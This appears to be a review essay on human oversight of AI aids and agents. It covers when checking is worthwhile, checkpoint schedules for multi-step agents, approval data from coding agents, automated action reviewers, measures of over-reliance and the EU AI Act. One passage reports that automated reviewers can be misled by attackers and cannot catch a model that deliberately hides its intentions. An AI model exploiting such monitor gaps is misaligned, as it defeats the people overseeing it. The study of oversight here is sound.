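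*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models what happens when a worker overestimates an AI. The worker sets up a project, lets the AI attempt it, and reviews the result for a time t. Review corrects a failed attempt with probability 1 − e^(−t). The worker wants to complete as many successful projects as possible in a fixed number of hours.

Suppose setting up a project takes an hour and t is also in hours. Working alone, the worker completes about 32 successful projects in 100 hours. With an AI that succeeds 20 per cent of the time, a worker who knows this rate spends about 50 minutes reviewing each project and completes 36. A worker who thinks the same AI succeeds half the time stops reviewing and starts 100 projects, of which only 20 succeed. If the AI succeeds only 10 per cent of the time and the worker overestimates it to the same degree, by the paper's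 definition, the worker still does some reviewing and completes 32, which is 12 more than with the better AI.

The model is less informative about highly reliable aids. Once the AI's true success rate in this example reaches one half, even a perfectly informed worker stops reviewing, so overestimating the AI does no further harm. The worker stops at that point because a failed project wastes only the time spent on it. If each failure also caused a serious loss, reviewing and knowing the true success rate would both remain worthwhile at much higher reliability. Qi and Wang expect mistaken beliefs to last, because AI performs unevenly across tasks, new models arrive within months and people often see only some of the results.

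### What an audit can and cannot fix

A standing audit answers several of these objections. It will reveal a large jump in the error rate, and it gives people a count to use instead of their impressions, which should help with learned carelessness and mistaken ideas about AI. Somebody has to tell the reviewers the results, including when the audit finds no errors. If an error wastes 500 minutes and jumps are rare, the reviewer can still leave well over 90% of outputs unchecked.

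But a checker needs a record of the aid's reliability before checking only rarely. A 2 per cent audit takes 37,500 outputs to accumulate 750 checks, so a new aid needs much heavier checking at first, as does an old one after a major update. A reviewer who checks all 20 outputs a day from an aid that changes every two months would finish building the record just as it went out of date. That reviewer would need other people's results to justify checking rarely.

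An audit is also inadequate where a single error is intolerable, because a 2 per cent audit misses about 60 errors before it catches one. Cases in which an error could kill someone need a check every time, even if the average error rate in other cases is low.

Neither an audit nor a check of every output helps if the check fails for the same reason as the aid, as the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty did. The reviewer then needs a source that is independent of the aid.

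## Whether the argument carries over to AI agents that work in many steps

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running commands and editing code, and chooses each action based on the last. A programmer can ask one to build a feature and come back an hour later to a finished change. While the agent runs, the user can watch it as an operator watches a process. At the end, the user can accept or reject the work, as with any other recommendation.

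### Small error rates over many steps

If each step has the same chance r of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all N steps are right is r^N. For an agent that is 99 per cent reliable per step, a 50-step task gives

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

so the agent makes at least one error in about 39 per cent of such tasks. To finish 99 per cent of them without an error, it could make only about one error in 5,000 steps.

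A reliability figure therefore means little unless the user knows whether it refers to steps or to whole tasks. If an agent is 99.9 per cent reliable per step, its error rate of 0.1 per cent is below the earlier 0.5 per cent threshold, so no single step is worth a two-minute check. But a 50-step task then has a 4.9 per cent chance of containing an error. If a check of the finished work still catches 80 per cent of errors and an uncaught error loses 500 minutes, the check is worth making when it takes less than about 19.5 minutes. Checking all 50 steps at two minutes each would take 100 minutes. So the decision to check depends largely on whether the user can judge the result without retracing the work.

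Developers often can't check everything a coding agent writes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

The compounding formula can overstate the risk of failure, because agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes. But an uncorrected early mistake can spoil everything after it. If an agent misreads the request at step 3, it may carry out the remaining 47 steps competently and still produce nothing useful.

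Some actions also cannot be undone. A user who finds a mistake in a report before sending it can still fix it, but checking afterwards will not bring back a sent email or a deleted file that had no backup. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to classify nearly a million agent actions, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A user who could recognise these actions would have to stop the agent only about once in 125 actions. At each stop, the user would have to check the results of earlier steps as well as the action itself, because after 30 unchecked steps at 99 per cent reliability, there is a 26 per cent chance that something has already gone wrong. For example, the command to send an email may be correct even though an earlier step put wrong figures in the email.

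### Where to place the checks

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when an agent should pause and ask its user to look. They first watched eight people use agents for five tasks, including planning a trip and playing a cooking game. People usually looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while the agent redid everything from that step on. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

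The model turns this sequence into an expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next look at step j. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

time to confirm step j
+ P(no error) × best expected time from j
+ the sum, over each step m where the first error could be, of P(first error at m) × (time to inspect steps i + 1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo m to j + best expected time from m − 1)

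The calculation works backwards from the last step, which always gets a check. For each starting point, it finds the next check that gives the lowest expected time. Steps can differ in reliability and in how long they take.

When steps are alike and errors are rare, the result is close to the square-root rule for running processes. If confirming takes c, each step has error rate p, and inspecting and redoing a step take g and h, the best number of steps between checks is about

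√(2c / (p × (g + h)))

The all-or-nothing rule for separate recommendations does not apply to agents that work in many steps, because an unnoticed error keeps wasting work until somebody checks. If confirming takes 20 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing a step takes 15, the user should check about every 14 steps when the agent is 99 per cent reliable per step, and about every 45 when it is 99.9 per cent reliable.

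Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images or played the cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds when people checked at the points set by the model and 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5 per cent. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks. The saving was about 29 per cent when the error came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task about 4.5 per cent longer.

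The average saving comes entirely from tasks in which the agent made an error, because intermediate checks only add time to the others. The simulated agent was only 87.5 to 93 per cent reliable per step, which Zhou and colleagues chose to match agents that completed about 30 per cent of long tasks. Agents have since become much better, and with a better agent the best schedule under the same model will often be a single check at the end. The model requires that last check, so it can't be used to decide whether to skip it. It also assumes that every check finds any error present, although people in the first study failed to identify an error in five of 40 trials.

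The model's main limit is that it counts only time. It assumes the agent can redo any wrong step, so a wrongly booked flight adds only the seconds needed to book another. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The rule for a single check can supplement the model before an irreversible action, because it counts the harm from an uncaught error.

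### Checking more does not mean finding more

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its work without much thought. Most of what the users described sounds like a reasoned choice about where to spend effort. They looked more closely when the stakes were high and less closely when they were short of time or the system had done well before. But several had noticed a lapse only after something went wrong, and one said that when really busy they might not realise they were accepting work without much thought.

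The researchers then asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had an error that made the supplied tests fail. In the other two, it had an error that the tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 undetected errors for which there were usable results. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory tests, but many of their extra checks could not have revealed the error. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds, so rerunning the supplied example or trying a cancelled charge would show nothing wrong. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the error, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

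For 34 of the 43 errors they failed to fix, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Like the Berlin trainees who remembered a normal reading they had never seen, these participants thought they had verified the work, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate decision to save effort. Some said the tasks felt unimportant, and a laboratory exercise gives little reason to be thorough. This can explain why participants checked lightly, but not why they were confident in their checks.

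Participants did better in the second half, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 51 per cent of the undetected errors, up from 28 per cent in the first half. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they aimed their checks better. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 undetected errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. All 11 of those cases came from six people, so the comparison is weak, though it fits the short memory for failures that Strickland and colleagues found.

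### What users approve and when they interrupt

Developers of coding agents can see how people supervise the agents in ordinary work. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked permission before running commands or changing files, unless the user turned the prompts off. In usage data from February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

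Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures and supports replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. Users approved 97 per cent of the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent source, containing logs of almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to publish them. Users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, and this rate stayed stable over time. After about 46 per cent of prompts, they objected to what the agent had done, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. People who volunteer to publish their sessions may supervise more closely than most.

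People who approve 97 per cent of an agent's commands may be approving them without reading, or they may be reading carefully and finding that 97 per cent are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its own coding agent, Codex, approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. Finding out whether people are reading requires showing them a command they ought to refuse.

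Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and the company had an interest in the result. But neither fact easily explains a catch rate so far below a tolerable one.

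Ignoring the prompts could still be sensible. If a prompt takes 5 seconds to read, reading catches 80 per cent of dangerous commands, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous, reading every prompt is worthwhile only if a dangerous command would lose the user more than about 17 hours. Overwriting a scratch file would lose far less time than that, and deleting a company's customer database would lose far more. A sensible user would therefore read some prompts and approve the others unread, but would have to know which ones to read before reading them.

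### The case that users are shifting sensibly

In its February study, Anthropic interpreted the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. On this view, users overseeing an agent need to be able to intervene when it matters, and approving every action is a poor use of their attention.

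The rejected plans support this. Correcting a plan wastes the least work because the work hasn't started, and Zhou and colleagues found that checking saved the most time on early errors. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed also intervened mainly when an agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they had asked. Such errors spoil later steps. The developers were least likely to approve an action without close review when it involved secrets or other sensitive files.

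Interruptions are weaker evidence of attention than they seem. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for them, only 32 per cent were to supply missing context or corrections. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because users had already got what they needed. Users who have turned off approvals can no longer stop an action by refusing it, so they will interrupt some actions they would once have refused, even if they pay no more attention than before. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

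Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it elsewhere. These developers approved actions without close review more often and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the rest. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported *more* approval without close review than others, for six of the seven types of action. These are people's own accounts of their habits, and a familiar command may need no close review. But if people were matching their checks to the possible harm, these developers should have reported less, which makes this the most awkward result for the sensible reading.

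### The case that oversight decays

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents wears down the abilities needed to oversee them. In their account, users have to pursue their own goals while judging whether each of the agent's actions is safe, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than anyone can read them. Users cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time they do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill they need to judge it.

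Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which may make users even less likely to review the work carefully.

There is good evidence that people take shortcuts when checking, including the programming experiment and the planted commands. The evidence for a lasting loss of the ability to check is weaker, and much of it comes from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, or an EEG study of people who wrote essays with a language model. To show that overseeing agents weakens this ability, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and test whether they catch fewer errors even when they try.

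If the skill does decay, Moray's defence of rare checking becomes harder to apply. Suppose the share of errors a user catches when checking falls from 80 to 40 per cent. The error rate at which a two-minute check becomes worthwhile then doubles, from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The user should therefore check less, which leaves even less practice. A user can make the right decision each day, given their current ability, and still end up unable to catch an error that matters.

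One of the three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as part of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The improvement in the programming experiment shows that people can learn quickly when somebody tells them what they missed, but ordinary users seldom get that information, especially about errors that cause no immediate trouble.

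Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better tools will solve the problem. They recommend letting users review related actions together and requiring explicit verification before consequential ones. Wu and colleagues found some support for giving people something concrete to inspect, since developers who examined line-by-line displays of changes were less likely to approve four types of action without close review. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that explanations can mislead and that no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. They also want employers to schedule breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output.

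Developers have adopted automated reviewers that take over most of the checks from the user. Anthropic's blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to its testers. With OpenAI's, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. In an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would previously have interrupted the user. The reviewer approves 713 of these and rejects seven. The agent finds a safer way to proceed in four of the seven cases, and the other three reach a person. A prompt that has already failed one review is much more likely to deserve attention than one of the original 720, so reading it has a much higher expected value.

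However, the user never sees the actions that the reviewer wrongly approves. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which an attacker could mislead the reviewer, and they warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Random audits of approved actions would show how often the reviewer fails, but they would come too late for any action that cannot be undone.

The last objection is that better-aligned agents, which reliably do what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this would require advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them. Training on users' preferences doesn't remove the problem, since people often prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. Mitchell and colleagues accept that such training can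 help if developers check users' approvals against an independent measure of how well those users oversaw the agent.

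## How to measure over-reliance when little checking may be right

Suppose one team works with a 90 per cent reliable aid and catches 80 per cent of its errors, while another works with a 99.9 per cent reliable aid and catches 30 per cent. Over 10,000 items, the first aid makes 1,000 errors and its team misses 200. The second aid makes ten errors and its team misses seven. The second team does much worse on conditional miss rate (70 per cent against 20) but much better on final error rate (0.07 per cent against 2).

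The conditional miss rate is the right measure of how well the checking works. A manager needs it to compare two screen layouts for the same aid, and so does anyone who relies on reviewers to catch errors if the aid gets worse. If the better aid's reliability fell to 90 per cent and the second team's habits stayed the same, that team would miss 700 errors. A customer choosing between the two services should look at the final error rate instead, provided the errors do equal harm.

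Neither rate includes the time spent checking, so judging whether a team checks too much or too little requires the total time spent on checks and lost to errors. As before, assume that a check takes two minutes and finds 80 per cent of errors, and that each uncaught error wastes 500 minutes. If the second team picks items at random, it must check 37.5 per cent of them to catch 30 per cent of the errors. It spends 7,500 minutes on checks and loses 3,500 to errors, a total of 11,000. Checking nothing would lose only 5,000, so the team is checking too much even though it misses 70 per cent of errors. But if each uncaught error wastes 5,000 minutes, the team is checking too little, because its total is 42,500 minutes and checking everything would reduce that to 30,000.

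The conditional miss rate is also hard to estimate for a good aid. If a team catches three errors out of ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 per cent. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 errors, and the better aid would make that many only over about 80,000 items. Experimenters therefore tend to use unreliable aids or plant errors, which creates other problems.

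### What common designs can and cannot show

Many experiments infer from a missed failure that people checked too little. A comparison group without the aid can show that the failure was detectable, but not how many people with the aid should have caught it. The inference is sound only if the researcher works out how many misses the best policy would produce. In the earlier model with one fault every ten hours, an operator following the best policy misses a third of faults. If 60 participants each faced one such fault, about 20 would miss it under that policy, and chance would rarely push the number above 27. Forty misses would be good evidence of too little checking, but 22 would be consistent with the best policy.

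Accident investigators see only the cases in which a skipped check mattered. They can establish how an error got through and whether a check would have revealed it, as the NTSB did with the second receiver on the Royal Majesty. To show that skipping the check was a mistake, they would also need to know how often crews skip it without harm. Suppose 95 per cent of crews that ran aground had skipped a cross-check, and 90 per cent of crews on ordinary voyages skip it too. Skipping it then only about doubles the risk. Whether that is too much depends on how small the risk was to begin with and how long the cross-check takes.

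Incident databases also leave out the occasions when people skipped a check and nothing went wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to label 1,339 reports of AI incidents. It counted a report as over-reliance if people had relied on an AI system without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. These reports can show that unverified output sometimes does harm, but it is easy to call verification inadequate once harm has followed.

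Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete standards, an organisation can later defend almost any arrangement for human oversight as the best possible one.

In many experiments, wrong advice is far more common than in ordinary use. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a chatbot with planted errors. The participants ranked items by their importance for survival, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the chatbot's account of the article and 20 in its travel advice, and measured over-reliance on these two tasks as the share of errors that remained in each participant's work.

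Such frequent errors provide plenty of data on whether people can find them, but they are a poor guide to how much people check in daily life. A participant who reasonably expects the chatbot to be as accurate as usual will check lightly and be scored as over-reliant. A participant who notices the first few errors has good reason to check everything, even if doing so with their usual chatbot might waste time. Researchers can avoid this by spreading rare errors over many people. If 500 people each review 200 outputs, one of which contains an error, the aid is 99.5 per cent reliable and the experiment still gives 500 chances to catch an error, though it requires 100,000 reviews.

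Participants often have little at stake, too. Liu and colleagues paid $25 for about an hour and a half, and warned that they might pay less to anyone who did not take the experiment seriously. An uncaught error therefore costs a participant almost nothing, so under the expected-value rule participants should check very little. Such an experiment can show whether people who check find the errors, but not whether they would check too little if the errors mattered to them.

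To test for over-reliance, researchers can attach prices to both errors and checks. Suppose one output in 20 is wrong, an uncaught error costs the participant $1, and a check costs 2 cents and catches any error. Checking an output then saves 5 cents on average, which is more than the check costs, so the participant should check. If an uncaught error costs only 20 cents, the average saving falls to 1 cent and checking is no longer worthwhile. The researcher therefore knows the right policy in both conditions, at least for a participant who cares only about the money.

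Scoring only excess trust also gives a perfect score to someone who rejects every output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses lawyers' use of AI, therefore recommends measuring both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment that shows why both measures are needed. Each of the three interventions it tested reduced over-reliance on language models in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting right answers as well as rejecting wrong ones. In some conditions, participants became more confident after making poor decisions.

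With a reliable aid, a small rise in wrongful rejections can outweigh a large improvement in catching errors. Suppose a warning raises the share of errors that people catch from 40 to 60 per cent, but lowers the share of correct outputs they accept from 98 to 95 per cent. Over 1,000 outputs from a 99 per cent reliable aid, people catch two more errors and reject about 30 more correct outputs. If each uncaught error wastes 500 minutes and each wrongful rejection wastes 50, the warning saves 1,000 minutes but wastes about 1,500.

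### Following an aid too often, or in the wrong cases

People may accept bad advice because they follow the aid too often, or because they follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure these faults separately. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements with the AI in which the person adopts the AI's answer. They then compare four average payoffs:

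- R₀, the rational baseline, is the payoff from always using the AI's answer or always using the person's, whichever is better on average.
- R, the rational benchmark, is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows the relevant probabilities and chooses the better answer in each case.
- Rₘ is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the person did, but can choose the best cases in which to do so.
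- B is the payoff that the person achieved.

The loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad, are then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right 90 per cent of the time on 60 of the questions and 20 per cent of the time on the other 40. Always following the AI gives 62 right answers and never following it gives 38, so R₀ is 62. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the 60 questions, overrules it on the 40, and gets 86 right answers.

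A real person might follow the AI on 50 of the 60 questions and 15 of the 40, and get 69 right. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 65 times would get 83 right. The reliance loss is 3/24, or 12.5 per cent, and the discrimination loss is 14/24, or about 58 per cent. This person follows the AI slightly too often, but telling them to trust it less would help very little unless they also learned when to distrust it.

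Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and co-workers, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo's team confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this worsened their results very little. Misjudging which of its answers to accept worsened them much more.

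In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the people's answers. The experiment was therefore badly suited to finding out whether people and AI do better together. This will often happen with highly reliable aids. When R − R₀ is tiny, dividing by it can also make a trivial loss look large, so researchers should report the losses in minutes or money as well.

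The benchmark can be hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews, because researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right about each one. Guo and colleagues treated the observed results as the true probabilities, which gives the ideal decision-maker too much knowledge and makes real people look worse. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that grouped similar cases.

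A bigger limitation for the dispute over checking is that the framework assumes people form their own judgement as well as consulting the AI. Researchers need that judgement to work out what would have happened if the person had ignored the advice. But a reviewer who accepts a forty-page report unread has no independent judgement of it, and would have to check the report to form one. Studies that require participants to give their own answers therefore make them do most of the work that a rational reviewer might choose to skip.

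Answering before seeing the advice may also change how people use it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it straight away.

### Adding the effort of checking

Researchers could extend the framework by subtracting c from the payoff for each check. The ideal decision-maker would start with only the information a real reviewer has before checking, and would choose which outputs to check. The rational benchmark would then be the payoff from the best checking policy.

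The earlier aid is about 99.9 per cent reliable overall. One output in twenty is recognisably difficult, and the aid gets 1 per cent of these wrong and 0.05 per cent of the rest. With the usual figures for checks and losses, five reviewers would spend or lose the following numbers of minutes over 1,000 outputs.

| What the reviewer does | Time spent on checks | Time lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
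| Checks the 50 difficult outputs | 100 | 288 | 388 |
| Checks the 50 difficult outputs and 50 others | 200 | 278 | 478 |
| Checks nothing | 0 | 488 | 488 |
| Checks 50 outputs at random | 100 | 468 | 568 |
| Opens the 50 difficult outputs but takes nothing in | 100 | 488 | 588 |

Three of these reviewers check 50 outputs each, but their totals differ by up to 200 minutes, and two of them do worse than the reviewer who checks nothing. A researcher who counted only checks would rate all three the same, while one who counted only missed errors would prefer the reviewer who checks 100 outputs to the one who checks the right 50.

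*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it, which takes effort. The main measure is regret, which is how much worse a user's choice is on average than the best choice available. Regret includes losses from unnecessary verification and unnecessary solo work as well as from excessive trust.

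A user who follows the best strategy can still appear to over-rely on the AI by the usual measure. Suppose the best strategy is always to accept the AI's answer, which is right 80 per cent of the time, partly right 10 per cent and wrong 10 per cent. If accepting a partly right answer scores half a point for over-reliance and accepting a wrong one scores a full point, this user averages 0.15.

The two measures can also give different answers about where the problem is worst. In Biswas's simulation of hard tasks, average over-reliance was higher with a poor AI than with a good one (0.28 versus 0.12), but average regret was lower (0.17 versus 0.44). These values depend on the parameters Biswas chose. Regret is much easier to calculate in a simulation, where the researcher knows every probability, than with real people.

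### Proposals for measuring reliance on language models

Ibrahim and colleagues explain why older measures work badly for chatbots. The simplest counts how often people agree with the AI, but they may have reached the same answer without it. Another counts how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's. A third, the weight of advice, measures how far people move a numerical estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who moves from 100 to 150 after advice of 200 scores 0.5. These measures work best when the AI gives a single answer, but a chatbot may argue for both sides of a decision, and a user may keep one paragraph of its reply and rewrite the rest.

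Ibrahim and colleagues propose comparing the AI's text with the user's final version, tracking the AI's influence during a conversation, and recording whether users open sources. They also suggest planting errors and plotting how often people rely on answers against how often those answers are correct. This would reveal both too little and too much reliance, so it is probably the most useful of their proposals for judging reliance on reliable aids.

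Some of their other suggestions would count sensible behaviour as a fault. They would define over-reliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. By that definition, someone who rightly accepts 1,000 outputs from a 99.9 per cent reliable aid over-relies about once. They also suggest that heavy reliance with little verification may indicate over-reliance even when traditional measures look fine. It may, but it is also the best policy when errors are rare and do little harm.

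Liu and colleagues propose watching how people work, because results alone cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". They recorded clicks, scrolling and typing, and used software to group similar sequences of actions. On the travel task, people with high over-reliance scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. People with low scores typically copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the pasted text. They also tended to read the task carefully at the start.

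These patterns could help software identify people who are likely to keep planted errors. They don't solve the problem that Liu and colleagues identified, because the researchers interpreted the patterns by comparing them with scores based on results. With an accurate chatbot, pasting whole paragraphs might be a sensible way to plan a trip. On the ranking task, some high scorers hesitated and questioned the chatbot before accepting its answer. The researchers had instructed it to defend its wrong ranking with convincing but false reasons, so these people tried to check in a way that could not work.

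*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a study of alarms, comes closer to measuring whether people check the right amount. It recorded how often people cross-checked an aid separately from how often they followed it blindly. Schuler's meta-analysis found that people cross-checked less as the aid's performance improved. In the experiments, participants used an aid to look for threats while doing a tracking task, and they accepted some loss of accuracy in finding threats so that they could attend more to the tracking. An accuracy score for the threats alone would have made that look like a failure. In one experiment, participants' behaviour also moved towards a calculated optimum as they gained experience, although Schuler cautions that the optimum needs more testing.

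### A procedure for testing whether people check enough

A researcher should set the standard before collecting data, and state whose effort and losses it includes. If an error would harm other people more than the checker, the researcher should report how the amount of checking compares with each party's optimum. The researcher should not call a standard an optimum if it ignores effort, as the one in the Berlin experiments did.

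Because the loss from an error is often a guess, it also helps to report the loss at which the verdict would change, such as the 2,500 minutes in the earlier example of the 99.9 per cent reliable aid. Readers who would estimate the loss differently can then judge for themselves.

The researcher should record checks directly during the experiment, for example by logging which sources people open or which tests they run. The researcher can compare people's responses with the best policy by varying both the aid's reliability and the loss from an error. The best policy for the usual two-minute check is as follows.

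| Loss from an uncaught error | 98% reliable aid | 99.9% reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | Check nothing | Check nothing |
| 500 minutes | Check everything | Check nothing |
| 5,000 minutes | Check everything | Check everything |

If people check less only because their attention drifts, they will check the better aid less even when an error loses 5,000 minutes. To find out whether people consider harm to others, the researcher can keep the loss the same but take it from another participant's pay. The researcher should also ask participants to estimate how often the aid is wrong. This helps distinguish people who follow a sensible policy based on a mistaken estimate, and so need better information, from those who know the error rate but still check badly and need a different kind of help.

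The results should include unnecessary checks and wrongly rejected outputs, as well as missed errors. In the three conditions where the best policy is to check nothing, anyone who checks is sceptical in Moray's sense, and the researcher can calculate the time they wasted.

Finally, the researcher has to find out what people learned from their checks. One way is to plant errors that resemble the aid's own mistakes and record, for each one, whether the person checked the output, whether that check could have revealed the error, and whether the person recognised it. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the missed errors were missed because people chose tests that could not reveal them, so running more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

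### What European law requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education and credit scoring. In the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Providers must supply these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output automatically.

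These rules do not yet apply. An amending law postponed them, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 14 does not specify how much checking is enough, either as a share of outputs to check or as an acceptable miss rate. The only number it sets is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

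The article gives some guidance on whose losses count. Under it, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an employer cannot justify rare checking merely because an error would do little harm to its reviewers or its finances. But the word "commensurate" still allows light checking where errors are rare and do little harm to anyone.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act's article on human oversight names excessive reliance but not excessive distrust. Providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to override too much, which would harm the organisations using the systems and the people whose cases they decide. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that a court could establish automation bias from a single decision, especially where nobody knows what the right decision would have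 been. They suggest that experts could examine records and time stamps for signs of inattention. A two-second approval suggests that nobody read the output, but showing that somebody should have read it would require calculating the possible harm.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways of testing whether an organisation complies. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that overseers have had training and that a stop button exists, but an organisation could pass even if its overseers catch nothing. Researchers could instead test whether overseers detect faulty outputs, which takes much more time and expertise. This would measure the conditional miss rate, but somebody would still have to decide what rate is acceptable for a given system.

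Technical standards could eventually provide more detail, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.
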